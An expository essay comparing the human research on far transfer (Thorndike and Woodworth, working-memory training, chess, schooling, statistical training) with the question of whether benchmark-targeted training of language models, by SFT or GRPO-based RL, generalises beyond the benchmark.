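# Does Training on Targeted Benchmarks Produce Far Transfer in Language Models?

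## What far transfer is, and what it means to train a model on a benchmark

Transfer of learning is the effect that learning one thing has on how well a learner does something else. Psychologists have studied it in people for more than a century, mostly in connection with schooling. Algebra teachers, for example, hope their pupils will use algebra outside the classroom. The question of transfer now also arises for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and often choose training material to raise particular benchmark scores. Does such training also make a model better at tasks unlike those on the benchmark?

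*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model further on 40,000 mathematics problems and nothing else, then tested it in several subjects. On AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, its accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.9%. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, it scored 58.6% before the training and 58.5% after. These two results suggest that the model improved at mathematics and gained nothing in law. Results in other subjects were mixed. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 17.5% to 20.3%, while of two medical tests, PubMedQA rose by two points and MedQA fell by almost three. Some of these changes may be noise. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so four points amount to about one more correct answer per run, and although Hu and colleagues averaged 16 runs of that test, they ran the legal and medical tests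 only once each.

### Near and far

Psychologists call transfer near or far depending on how closely the practised task is related to the new one. In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) define near transfer as the generalisation of skills across closely related domains, such as studying algebra to get better at geometry, and far transfer as generalisation across domains that are only loosely related, such as studying algebra to improve in Chinese. They concede that the definition is qualitative and leaves some cases in doubt, but hold that most are easy to decide. Their example is the "n-back" memory exercise, in which a person watches a stream of items and reports whenever the current one matches the item *n* places earlier. If practising 2-back improved someone's performance on 3-back, that would be near transfer, whereas an improvement on an IQ test would be far transfer.

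By this definition, transfer from mathematics to law is plainly far, but transfer from mathematics to programming is harder to classify. A finer scheme helps with such cases. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) argued that a century of dispute about far transfer had made little progress because researchers were comparing "apples and oranges". They proposed nine dimensions along which a trained task and a later task can differ.

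Three of the nine concern what transfers. The first is the learned skill, which may be a narrow procedure or a general principle. The second is the performance change, meaning the type of improvement the researcher looks for, such as greater speed, accuracy or a better approach. The third is memory demands, which depend on how much the learner must recall unaided. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, explains that memory demands matter because a student must recognise that earlier knowledge is relevant, recall it correctly and apply it, and can fail at any of these steps. For example, a student may understand energy well in chemistry but never think of it in biology.

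The other six dimensions describe the context: the knowledge domain, the physical setting, the time between learning and use, the function of the task (such as schoolwork or play), the social setting, and the modality, meaning the form of the task and the answer. Two of them need adapting for language models. The closest equivalent of a physical setting is the software around the model. A model's weights stay fixed after training, so it doesn't forget over time, and the length of the task is a more useful measure of time than the delay before it.

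The table places three cases on these dimensions. In the last case, a model is trained on exam questions in a subject and then has to do a week-long job in that subject.

| Dimension | Mathematics to code | Mathematics to medicine | Exam question to week-long job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | Some shared procedures, such as working through cases | General habits only, such as checking an answer | Shared procedures, but the job also needs planning |
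| Performance change | Accuracy in both | Accuracy in both | From a correct answer to a usable product |
| Memory demands | The mathematics in a problem is often visible | Little in the question points back to the training | The model must choose the right skill again and again |
| Knowledge domain | Neighbouring | Distant | The same |
| Physical setting | Text prompt in both | Text prompt in both | From a prompt to a computer with files and tools |
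| Time | Minutes in both | Minutes in both | From minutes to days |
| Function | Test in both | Test in both | From a test to paid work |
| Social setting | Alone in both | Alone in both | From working alone to dealing with clients and colleagues |
| Modality | From a number to a program | From a number to a choice among options | From a short answer to documents, code and messages |

Transfer from mathematics to medicine is far in knowledge but near in almost every other respect. In the week-long job, the subject stays the same while nearly all of the surroundings change. Both count as far transfer, but a model could manage one and fail at the other. This is why Barnett and Ceci thought it misguided to look for a single effect size for far transfer. Gobet and Sala, who read the evidence from humans as negative for every kind of far transfer they examined, do not accept that the kinds must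 differ and want this tested.

Hu and colleagues measured one part of the distance between subjects. They had a strong model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, work through 1,470 benchmark tasks, and a second model labelled each step by type, such as restating the question, setting up, planning, carrying out a step or verifying. They then compared the mix of steps in different subjects using the Jeffreys divergence, which is zero when two mixes are identical and grows as they diverge. The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and a group of knowledge-heavy tests that included law, finance and medicine, and 0.69 between code and that group. Within the knowledge-heavy group, two tests differed by 0.19 on average. A model that moves from finance questions to medical ones without leaving its "domain" may therefore face about as large a change in the mix of steps as one that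 moves from mathematics to code. The measure covers only the type of step, and leaves out the facts that a doctor or a lawyer has to know.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable values called parameters. The small model in the experiment above has 1.5 billion of them. In *pretraining*, developers split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and run them through the network. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After many such adjustments, the model can continue almost any text, including a legal brief or a half-finished proof. Its training data has therefore already included law and medicine before benchmark training begins.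 If its legal score rises after training on mathematics, the legal knowledge was already there from pretraining.

Researchers measure the effect of training by comparing the trained model with the *base model*, the model as it was before that training. A base model may already have had some training beyond pretraining. Hu and colleagues started with a model that had been trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, so their 40,000 problems were not its first training in mathematics.

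Two methods of further training matter most here. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, applied both to the same set of mathematics problems. For *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), they had a larger model write full solutions, discarded those with wrong final answers, and trained a smaller model to reproduce the rest token by token. SFT works the same way as pretraining, but on a small, carefully chosen body of text. The smaller model picks up the larger one's phrasing and layout along with its mathematics, because training rewards it for matching every token.

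For *reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards*, Huan and colleagues kept only the questions and the correct final answers. The model wrote its own attempts, and an automatic check decided which succeeded. Hu and colleagues gave a mathematics attempt a reward of 1 if its answer was equivalent to the correct one and 0 otherwise. A program received a 1 if it passed every test in a prepared set. When they inspected 100 training examples by hand, the rewards were correct 94% of the time in mathematics and 99% in code. Because the check has to be automatic, the method is less suited to work that has no short, checkable answer, such as a legal memorandum.

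A reward of 1 or 0 means little by itself, since an easy problem yields many correct attempts and a hard one few. The usual solution, and the one in all these experiments, is to compare attempts at the same problem with one another. The method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, had their models make 16 attempts at each problem. Suppose that 4 of the 16 are correct. The average reward of the group is then 0.25, so each correct attempt lies 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below it. In its standard form GRPO divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.43:

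advantage of an attempt = (its reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

A correct attempt receives an advantage of about +1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. The procedure then changes the parameters to make the tokens in correct attempts more probable and those in wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to their advantages. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, including those in a pointless detour on the way to a correct answer.

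If all 16 attempts succeed, or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing in that round. The model therefore learns from problems it already solves some of the time. The method also needs many attempts. Cheng and colleagues ran 200 training steps with 512 problems each, or roughly 1.6 million attempts in all.

### Pass@1 and Pass@N

A model normally chooses its tokens with some randomness, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. *Pass@1* is the share of problems it solves in a single attempt, and *Pass@N* is the share it solves at least once in N attempts. Researchers usually average Pass@1 over several attempts to make it less noisy. In *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (2026), for example, each model answers every question eight times. Pass@1 is the average correctness of the eight answers, and Pass@8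 measures whether at least one of them is correct.

If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, its chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. A benchmark's Pass@N is the average of this probability over its problems. For example, if a base model solves each of a benchmark's two problems 10% of the time, its Pass@1 is 10% and its Pass@16 is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. Suppose training then raises the success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. The model now succeeds more often on a single attempt, so Pass@1 rises to 45%, but it can no longer solve the second problem in any number of attempts, so Pass@16 falls to 50%.

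Pass@1 is the relevant measure for someone who asks a model a question once. Pass@N at a large N comes closer to measuring which problems the model can solve at all, but it can mislead where guessing is easy. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random has a 99% chance of choosing the right answer at least once in 16 attempts.

### Four grades of targeted training

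"Training on a benchmark" can mean several different things, and much disagreement about transfer comes from confusing them. They can be roughly ordered by how closely the training material resembles the test.

At one end, a developer trains on the test questions themselves, either on purpose or because copies of them are in the training text (contamination). The model's score can then rise without any gain in skill. The answer to every AIME problem is a whole number below 1,000, so a model could get full marks on AIME 2024 by memorizing thirty numbers. If that model did not improve at law, the result would not be evidence about whether learning mathematics helps with law, because the model might not have learned any mathematics.

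Many benchmarks have a training split, which developers can train their models on, and a test split, which they are supposed to leave out of training. A model that trains on the first and improves on the second has at least learned something that works on new questions. But the questions in both splits have the same origin, the same format and much the same mix of topics, so the standard test in machine learning is by design a test of near transfer. For example, part of the data that Huan and colleagues used comes from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and one of their tests, MATH500, consists of 500 problems from the same collection. Machine-learning researchers want a test set that represents the training set, which *Training Humans and Machines* (2018) compares to the way psychologists studying human learning look for components that two skills share.

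Look-alike tasks, which resemble the benchmark but come from elsewhere, are further out. Hu and colleagues took their mathematics training problems from a public collection and removed any that overlapped with their tests. If they removed all the overlap, a gain on AIME after this training cannot come from memorized AIME answers. It may still come partly from practice with short, self-contained problems that each have one numerical answer, a form that real work seldom takes.

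Environments that a developer builds with an evaluation in mind are the furthest from the test. An environment is a software setting in which the model takes many steps, such as opening files and running commands, before an automatic check scores the result. For example, SWE-bench Verified asks models to repair faults in real software projects. To improve a model's score on it, a developer could collect thousands of other projects with known faults and reward the model for each repair. The training need not include any test items, and the model practises skills that many jobs require, such as finding its way around unfamiliar files and recovering from its own mistakes.

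A finding about one of these grades may not hold for the next, because the gain in score has a different cause in each. Cheng and colleagues found some direct evidence of this when they fitted curves to the first 200 steps of their training runs and used them to predict scores up to step 350. The predictions worked well on tests of mathematics, which dominated the training, but were much less reliable for coding and planning. The researchers note that two earlier studies of how RL gains grow with computing power tested models only on unseen problems of the same kind as the training problems, where such predictions are safest.

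Outsiders often cannot tell which grade they are looking at. When Hu and colleagues surveyed existing models, they included only those whose RL training data was public. Without that information, nobody can tell which tests lie outside the training domain. The more closely a training environment copies a real workplace, the more useful the resulting model is likely to be there, but the less its success depends on far transfer. A model that repairs software well after practising thousands of software repairs has shown near transfer, however impressive the work.

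## The human evidence that practice stays narrow

Schools once relied on far transfer to justify much of what they taught. According to the doctrine of formal discipline, certain subjects, above all Latin, Greek and mathematics, strengthen the mind in general, as exercise strengthens a muscle. Plato wrote in the *Republic* that even slow people become quicker at other studies once they have practised arithmetic. In 1828 the faculty of Yale College defended its compulsory classical courses on similar grounds. It distinguished the "discipline" of the mind, meaning the power to think well about anything, from its "furniture", meaning knowledge. On this view, pupils who never read Latin after leaving school would still reason and remember better for having studied it.

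The psychologist William James tested one version of the claim on himself and described the result in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He learned 158 lines of a Victor Hugo poem in about 132 minutes, spread over eight days. For the next 38 days he trained his memory by learning the first book of Milton's *Paradise Lost*. When he went back to Hugo and learned another 158 lines, he needed about 152 minutes. James blamed the slower time partly on tiredness from other work, but he found no sign that the training had improved his memory.

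### Estimating areas and marking words

The psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth turned this kind of trial into a general method in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901). They tested people on one task, trained them on another until they had clearly improved, and then repeated the first test. If the training had strengthened a general power such as attention or judgement, people should also have improved at the task they had not practised. Thorndike and Woodworth thought it already clear that practice in noticing words, for example, does nothing for mental arithmetic. They therefore kept the two tasks similar and measured what is now called near transfer, which is how far practice spreads among tasks that most people would call the same skill.

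In one experiment, people judged the areas of pieces of paper in square centimetres, with three squares of known size in front of them. Some pieces were rectangles of nearly the same proportions, and others were triangles, circles and irregular figures. Each person then practised on rectangles only for 1,000 to 2,000 trials, checking the true area immediately after each guess. Afterwards they judged the original pieces again, without feedback. The table shows each person's average error after training as a percentage of their error before it, so a lower figure means a larger improvement. For the practised task, it shows the error in late guesses as a percentage of the error in early ones.

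| Person | Practised task (rectangles, with feedback) | Rectangles, no feedback | Other shapes, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| T. | 31% | 67% | 70% |
| Be. | 45% | 29% | 19% |
| Br. | 37% | 61% | 83% |
| J. W. | 77% | 111% | 175% |
| W. | 83% | 26% | 118% |
| E. B. | 8% | 42% | 75% |

Five of the six people improved more on rectangles than on other shapes, and two got worse at judging other shapes. The exception, Be., had noticed that their guesses were consistently too low and learned to correct for it, which helps as much with other shapes as with rectangles.

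Even with rectangles alone, people learned to judge particular sizes, and what they knew about one size did not always help with the next. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for a rectangle of 41 square centimetres but only 3.1 for one of 42. Thorndike and Woodworth calculated how often chance alone would produce such differences in error between neighbouring sizes, and ruled it out in four of the six sets of judgements they examined.

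In another experiment, five people practised marking every word on a page that contained both an *e* and an *s*. Before and after this training, Thorndike and Woodworth had them mark words with other pairs of letters, misspelled words, and the letter A on a sheet of 500 capitals. Eight other people took three of the tests twice with no training in between. They also became 5% to 14% faster, though they missed more words, so part of any gain in speed in the trained group came from retaking the test. The trained group's accuracy improved most when the new pair shared a letter with the practised pair, as *s* and *p* or *e* and *r* do. In a related trial, one person spent about 250 minutes marking verbs and became 30% quicker at it. On other parts of speech, the same person's time fell by only about 4%, and errors rose from 15 to 50.

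The experiments tested very few people by modern standards, and the area experiment had no untrained group. Thorndike and Woodworth called the experiments rough and warned readers not to take any individual's record too seriously. Still, the general pattern in task after task was that people improved greatly at what they practised, less at closely related tasks, and sometimes not at all.

### Identical elements

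Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice spreads only where two tasks have "identical elements", meaning components in common. An element can be content, such as the letter *s*, a habit, such as how one's eyes move down a column of print, or an idea. For example, someone who remembers what a rectangle of 49 square centimetres looks like can use it to judge the area of a triangle. Be.'s rule about low guesses was also an element. Thorndike and Woodworth described the mind as "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations", and saw no evidence of anything further, such as a general faculty of attention that grows stronger with use.

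If transfer depends on shared components, near transfer should be common and far transfer rare, because distant tasks have few components in common. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), give the example of analytic geometry, which should help a student with calculus because the two subjects overlap, while there is no clear reason to expect Latin sentence structure to help. Research on chess experts fits this account, since strong players recognize tens of thousands of meaningful arrangements of pieces, which are of no use outside chess.

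A weakness of the theory is that it gives no independent way to list a task's elements. After any successful transfer, a psychologist can point to something the two tasks share and call it an element. Elements can also be general. Be.'s rule, for example, would help with any quantity that a person tends to underestimate. The theory therefore does not rule out broad transfer, but it implies that anyone who expects broad transfer should be able to name the shared component that would produce it.

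Thorndike and Woodworth ended by calling for similar measurements of school subjects, and in 1924 Thorndike published a study of this kind. More than 8,000 American high-school pupils took a test of general reasoning at the beginning and end of a school year. He compared pupils whose timetables were alike except for one or two subjects, and allowed for the gain that pupils with the same starting score usually made. If Latin or geometry trained the mind, pupils who took them should have gained clearly more than those who took bookkeeping or cookery. But the differences between subjects were small, and Latin had no special advantage. A pupil's starting score mattered far more than the subjects they studied. Thorndike concluded that Latin and mathematics had gained their reputation because able pupils chose them.

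Pupils chose their subjects, or their schools chose for them, so the study was not a true experiment. It also compared subjects with one another, so it could not detect a benefit that all school subjects share. But formal discipline made a claim about particular subjects, and the study's evidence against that claim was hard to rebut.

### The claim that memory training raises intelligence

The hope of training the mind in general returned when computers became cheap. In *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008), Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues reported that practice on a memory task had raised adults' fluid intelligence, the ability to reason and solve new problems without relying on earlier knowledge. The task was dual n-back, a harder form of the n-back exercise. People follow a series of spoken letters and the positions of a square on a screen at the same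 time, and respond when either matches the one *n* steps earlier. The program raises *n* when they do well and lowers it when they do badly. The researchers also found that people who trained for longer gained more, as one would expect if the training caused the gains.

The idea was plausible because dual n-back exercises working memory, the capacity to hold and work with information for a short time, and people with more of this capacity usually score higher on tests of fluid intelligence. The two share about half of their variance. But as Redick, Shipstead and colleagues point out in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training* (2013), the other half is not shared, so working memory could improve without any effect on intelligence. Thorndike and Woodworth had similarly argued in 1901 that two abilities may go together because some people are born with more of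 both, not because improving one improves the other.

Redick and colleagues also examined the evidence behind the 2008 result, which combined four small studies of 8, 12, 17 and 19 training sessions. Some groups had as few as seven or eight people. The studies used two different intelligence tests, and the time limit for one of them was ten minutes in two studies and twenty minutes in another. Taken separately, two of the four studies showed transfer. The published result compared the trained groups only with people who had done nothing between the tests.

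Redick and colleagues had 24 young adults practise dual n-back for 20 sessions of 30 to 40 minutes each. A second group of 29 spent the same number of sessions searching for a letter F among similar shapes. Both tasks became harder as people improved. This kind of search is demanding, but earlier research had found that it hardly depends on working memory. A third group of 20 only took the tests. All three groups took 17 tests before, halfway through and after the training. Eight measured fluid intelligence, and the rest measured working memory, multitasking, vocabulary, general knowledge and mental speed.

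Both trained groups became much better at their own task, but neither gained significantly more than the untrained group on any of the 17 tests. Dual n-back also showed no advantage over visual search. Three of the reasoning tests were too easy to leave much room for improvement, but excluding them did not change the result. With 73 people, the experiment had a better than 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, and the effect reported in 2008 was larger than that. The experiment could easily have missed a very small effect.

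A second team got the same result. In *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* (2013), young adults again trained on dual n-back for 20 sessions, while a matched group practised tracking moving objects and a third group did no training. The trained people kept their skill at the practised tasks for at least six months, but they did not improve on any other test of intelligence, memory, speed or reading.

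### Why active controls matter

A passive control group, such as the eight untrained people who marked words in 1901, takes the same tests as the trained group and does nothing in between. Comparing the two groups accounts for the effect of taking a test twice, but not for other differences between them. The trained people have spent weeks with the researchers and know they have been working at something difficult, so they may expect to do better and try harder on the final test. An active control group does another activity that is just as demanding and that its members also expect to help them. If the trained group still gains more, the difference is more likely to come from the training.

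Redick and colleagues found that people's reports of improvement did not match their test results. At the end of the study, 10 of the 23 people in the dual n-back group said that the study had changed how they went about their daily lives, and some reported better concentration in class or a better memory for orders at work. Only 5 of the 49 people in the other two groups said the same. The tests showed no difference between the groups, so relying on self-reports would have made the training look successful.

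Pooled results show the same problem on a larger scale. Monica Melby-Lervåg and Charles Hulme combined 22 comparisons from studies of working memory training to measure its effect on nonverbal reasoning. Redick and colleagues report the effect as 0.38 standard deviations in the 12 comparisons with untreated control groups and 0.00 in the 10 with treated ones. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, found a similar drop when they pooled studies of children. The apparent effect of music lessons on cognitive and school tests was 0.25 against untreated controls and 0.03 against treated ones. For memory training, it fell from 0.18 to 0.05.

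The choice of active control task also matters. Gobet and Sala describe a laboratory in Padua that ran more than ten studies of memory training in older adults and found medium to large benefits in nearly all of them. Its control groups often filled in questionnaires about their lives, which takes little mental effort. When other researchers compared the same training with a demanding visual search task, they found a small gain on similar memory tasks and no far transfer.

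Some researchers doubt that the type of control group matters much. Au and colleagues pooled earlier meta-analyses and found no meaningful difference between active and passive controls. Gobet and Sala object that this analysis counted some studies more than once, stopped at 2016, and mixed near transfer, where expectation seems to matter little, with far transfer. Their own estimates of the placebo effect vary, from at most 0.15 to 0.20 in memory training to none in video-game training. Comparing studies with different controls can also mislead, because researchers who set up active controls may be more careful in other ways. In that case, the large early effects would still be inflated, but by something else about the weaker studies.

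### Larger trials

Small studies can miss real effects and exaggerate the ones they find. Sala and colleagues calculate that a study with 20 people per group, about the median in this field, has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is as large as 0.8 or 0.9 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.3 would take about 175 people per group, and by the same arithmetic an effect of 0.12 would take more than a thousand. When a study of 40 people reports a significant gain in intelligence, the gain is either real and very large or, more probably, exaggerated by chance.

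In 2010 Adrian Owen and colleagues published a trial large enough to detect small effects, in which 11,430 people recruited from viewers of a BBC science programme trained online for six weeks. One group practised reasoning and planning, and a second practised memory, attention, mathematics and visual tasks like those in commercial brain-training games. A third, the active control group, looked up answers to obscure general-knowledge questions. Both training groups improved on the tasks they practised, but the researchers found no evidence of transfer to four other tests, even where the skills were closely related. The second group's memory for digits rose by 0.03 digits, less than the 0.2 gained by the control group, which had no memory training.

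Critics of this trial pointed to the small amount of training. It required only ten minutes a day, three days a week, or three hours in all, compared with ten hours or more in the experiment by Redick and colleagues. However, longer use does not seem to help. *A Large-Scale, Cross-Sectional Investigation Into the Efficacy of Brain Training* (Hampshire, Sandrone and Hellyer, 2019) used two internet surveys, with 60,222 participants in total, to compare people who had used such programs for various lengths of time with people who had not. Those who trained had no advantage in working memory, reasoning or verbal ability. A survey is weaker evidence than a trial, because people who worry about their memory may be more likely to take up brain training, which could hide a benefit. *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed* (Aksayli, Sala and Gobet, 2019) pooled 50 studies of Cogmed, a commercial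 working-memory program that requires weeks of practice, and again found far-transfer effects close to zero.

Chess is a more promising case in some ways, because it is a rich activity that people pursue for years. Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability, and stronger players score higher than weaker ones. Sala and Gobet pooled the studies of chess lessons available in 2017 and found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations for children's cognitive and school results. But only one of those studies had an active control group, and the benefit in that study was 0.10.

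The Education Endowment Foundation's *Chess in Primary Schools* describes a much larger test of the benefit, with 4,009 pupils in 100 schools in England. According to the trial's ISRCTN registry entry, *Chess in schools and community*, the researchers randomly assigned whole schools to chess lessons or a comparison group, so keener families or abler children could not opt into chess. In the chess schools, children aged nine and ten received 30 hours of lessons from experienced players over a school year, usually in place of music or physical education. The researchers found no evidence of an effect on mathematics, reading or science in national examinations taken a year after the lessons ended.

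The comparison schools carried on as usual, so the control was passive. That would be a serious flaw in a study that found a benefit, but it makes this null result more convincing, because any boost from novelty or expectation would have favoured the chess group. The trial leaves open whether the children gained something that faded within the year, and whether several years of serious play would do more than 30 hours of lessons.

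Sellers of mental training for athletes have made similar promises. Fransen (2024), in *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer*, discusses a review of commercial devices in which only one study had tested performance in a sport. That study compared nine footballers who used a device for tracking moving objects with seven who did not. Coaches rated the trained players' passing as improved, but not their dribbling or shooting. The study had only 16 players and measured three outcomes, so one improvement is weak evidence of transfer.

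### What the pooled results show

Sala and colleagues combined most of this research in a 2019 second-order meta-analysis. An ordinary meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. A second-order meta-analysis averages the results of several meta-analyses and tests whether they differ by more than chance would explain. This one covered 14 meta-analyses with 21,968 participants in 332 samples, of which 99 concerned near transfer and 233 concerned far transfer.

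The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 standard deviations before any correction, or a little under two points on an IQ scale. It fell to 0.00 when the researchers kept only the comparisons with active controls and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. Gobet and Sala give the figures for each kind of training. In the table, "exergames" are video games that involve physical exercise.

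| Training and trainees | All control groups, uncorrected | Active controls only, corrected | Samples behind the corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory training, typically developing children | 0.13 | 0.01 | 15 |
| Memory training, children with learning disabilities | 0.12 | 0.02 | 12 |
| Memory training, adults | 0.12 | 0.00 | 27 |
| Memory training, older adults | 0.13 | 0.01 | 16 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | −0.01 | 34 |
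| Other video games, adults | 0.15 | 0.00 | 6 |
| Video games, older adults | 0.04 | −0.03 | 4 |
| Music, children | 0.19 | −0.02 | 17 |
| Chess, children | 0.13 | 0.01 | 3 |
| Exergames, older adults | 0.15 | −0.02 | 8 |

The uncorrected averages run from 0.04 to 0.19, with music higher than video games, but these differences are no evidence that any kind of training works better than the rest. Sala and colleagues compared the variance among the ten averages with the variance that sampling error alone would produce. The observed variance was 0.00129 and the expected variance was 0.00235, so the averages differed by less than one would expect if every kind of training had exactly the same effect. Other researchers object to pooling such unlike programs, but the separate rows of the table lead to the same conclusion as the total.

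The corrected averages are closer together still, with a variance of 0.00014 against the 0.00302 expected from chance. The correction for publication bias may have pulled them together, so it would be unwise to treat the ten near-zero figures as precise measurements. The chess figure is the weakest because it rests on only three samples, and their results vary enough that the average could be off by 0.1 or more in either direction. The case against chess depends much more on the English school trial than on this average.

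Defenders of cognitive training have pointed out that the people who improve most on the practised task also tend to improve most on the other tests, which might suggest that an average of zero hides a real benefit for some people. Gobet and Sala reply that such a correlation can arise without any effect of training, for example because someone who is more alert on the day of the final tests will do better on all of them. They also argue that if training helped some people and did nothing for the rest, the average would be above zero. For the average to be exactly zero, the training would have to harm others, and nobody has suggested why practising a memory game should make a person less intelligent. This argument is sound for large benefits, but a small benefit for a small minority would barely move the average.

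Gobet and Sala conclude that far transfer from cognitive training does not exist, and that funders should spend their money elsewhere. Sala and colleagues call the failure of trained skills to generalize "an invariant of human cognition". The evidence supports the conclusion about cognitive training well, but the claim about human cognition in general goes beyond the data. The studies cover a handful of activities that people practised for weeks or months, and they nearly always measured the outcome with tests of general ability or school subjects.

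Near transfer holds up in comparisons with active controls. In the studies of children that Sala and Gobet pooled, working memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.46 against passive controls and 0.44 against active ones, so expectation can explain very little of the gain. But near transfer is limited. In *Working Memory Training May Increase Working Memory Capacity but Not Fluid Intelligence* (2013), Harrison, Shipstead and colleagues trained people on "span" tasks, in which they memorize a list while doing something else between the items. The trainees improved on similar tasks with different materials, but not on tests of fluid intelligence. Redick and colleagues trained people on n-back and found no gain even on two span tasks. Psychologists use both n-back and span tasks to measure working memory, but people who do well on one often do only moderately well on the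 other, so the two may have fewer components in common than the term "working memory" suggests.

*Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* (Syed, Lum and colleagues, 2024) combined six meta-analyses of randomized trials and found an average improvement of 0.335 in working memory. For memory exercises this is near transfer, and the figure is in line with the earlier ones. Syed and colleagues also included mindfulness, physical exercise and video games. They had expected memory exercises to do best, but found no significant difference between the types of training. If meditation or exercise improves working memory as much as practising memory tasks does, then shared components do not fully explain the gain. However, trials without active controls were eligible, so expectation may account for part of it. Syed and colleagues think the practical benefit may be minimal.

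Even near transfer does not always appear. In *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?* (2025), 103 healthy older adults spent three months using either a commercial brain-training app or an active control program. The app's users improved on every task they practised, but they did no better than the control group on separate tests of working memory, attention, speed and language, even when a test resembled a task in the app.

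## The human evidence that some training spreads

Most of the training that failed to spread lasted weeks, and much of it consisted of a single game. Schooling lasts years and covers many subjects, and it provides the strongest evidence that learning can have broad effects. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) pooled 28 studies with about 616,000 participants and estimated that an extra year of education raises intelligence test scores by roughly one to five IQ points, where the standard deviation is 15.

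### Schooling and intelligence scores

People with more education score higher on intelligence tests, but more able students also tend to stay in education longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob therefore included only studies that tried to separate the effect of schooling from this selection.

Some of the studies tested the same people twice, on average at about 12 and again in their sixties, to see whether those with more education scored higher than their early results would predict. Others used changes in the law. Norway, for example, raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, at different times in different areas, so researchers could compare young men who had to stay on with others who could leave. As Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) explain in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, the comparison covered more than 100,000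 men who took an IQ test on entering military service, and showed a gain of 3.7 points per year of schooling. The remaining studies used birthday cut-offs. Two children born a few weeks apart can be in different school years, so researchers can separate the effect of a year at school from the effect of being a year older.

| Design | IQ points per extra year | Corrected for publication bias | Main weakness |
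|---|---|---|---|
| Same people tested early and late | 1.2 | 1.1 | The early test measures ability imperfectly |
| Change in the law | 2.1 | 1.4 | Covers mainly pupils who would otherwise have left early |
| Birthday cut-off | 5.2 | 4.2 | No study followed the children into adulthood |

Some pupils score below their true ability on an early test. Among people with the same early score, those who go on to university are therefore probably abler on average than those who do not, and would score higher later even if university taught them nothing. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* makes this criticism of the evidence on higher education, and finds a smaller benefit after allowing for measurement error. The studies of changes in the law do not depend on an early test. The benefit they estimated also did not decline significantly with age. It was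 1.7 points for people tested at 18 and 2.4 for people tested at 71.

Part of the gain is near transfer, since some of the tests covered reading, arithmetic and other things schools teach directly. In the birthday studies, a year of school added 6.2 points on tests of this kind and 3.8 on the rest, which included reasoning and mental speed. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not tell whether schooling had raised general ability or a collection of specific skills, because most of the studies analysed each test separately. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that school may help pupils with unfamiliar problems by teaching them better strategies and test-taking skills, or by placing demands on their memory and reasoning for years.

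These results are compatible with Thorndike's 1924 study, which could not detect a benefit shared by all school subjects. The estimate from changes in the law is that a full year of school adds 2.1 points, or about 0.14 standard deviations. This small effect helps to explain why brain training has disappointed, since 20 half-hour sessions of dual n-back are unlikely to do more than a year of school.

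### Teaching a rule

Much shorter training has also helped with a wide range of problems. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people the law of large numbers, the principle that a large random sample usually reflects a population better than a small one. Their 347 participants then wrote answers to 18 problems, 15 of which called for this principle. In one, a man plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes a day and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which pays better. A good answer is that the first man has seen too few results to judge.

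People with no training used statistical reasoning in 42% of their answers. The figure was 54% for people who studied three worked examples, 56% for people who read a four-page explanation and watched the experimenter draw samples from an urn of coloured gumballs, and 64% for people who did both, which took about 25 minutes. Fong and colleagues rated 54% of the untrained group's statistical answers as good, compared with 71% for the group that did both.

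The worked examples all concerned objectively measurable things, like sports results. But people who studied only these examples improved just as much on problems about games of chance and about personal impressions, such as choosing a college. The type of problem mainly affected whether people thought of statistics at all. Across all the groups, people thought of statistics in 75% of answers about chance and 33% of answers about impressions. Once they did, they reasoned about equally well in both cases.

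The experiment's main weakness is that the test booklet told trained participants that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems, and they took the test immediately. The hint alone was not enough, since people who received only a one-sentence definition and a brief example reached 44%, hardly better than the untrained group. But a person who knows the rule still has to notice when it applies, and outside a laboratory there is usually no hint. To address this, Fong and colleagues ran a later experiment that tested people entirely outside the setting of their statistics training, and reported that the benefit could persist.

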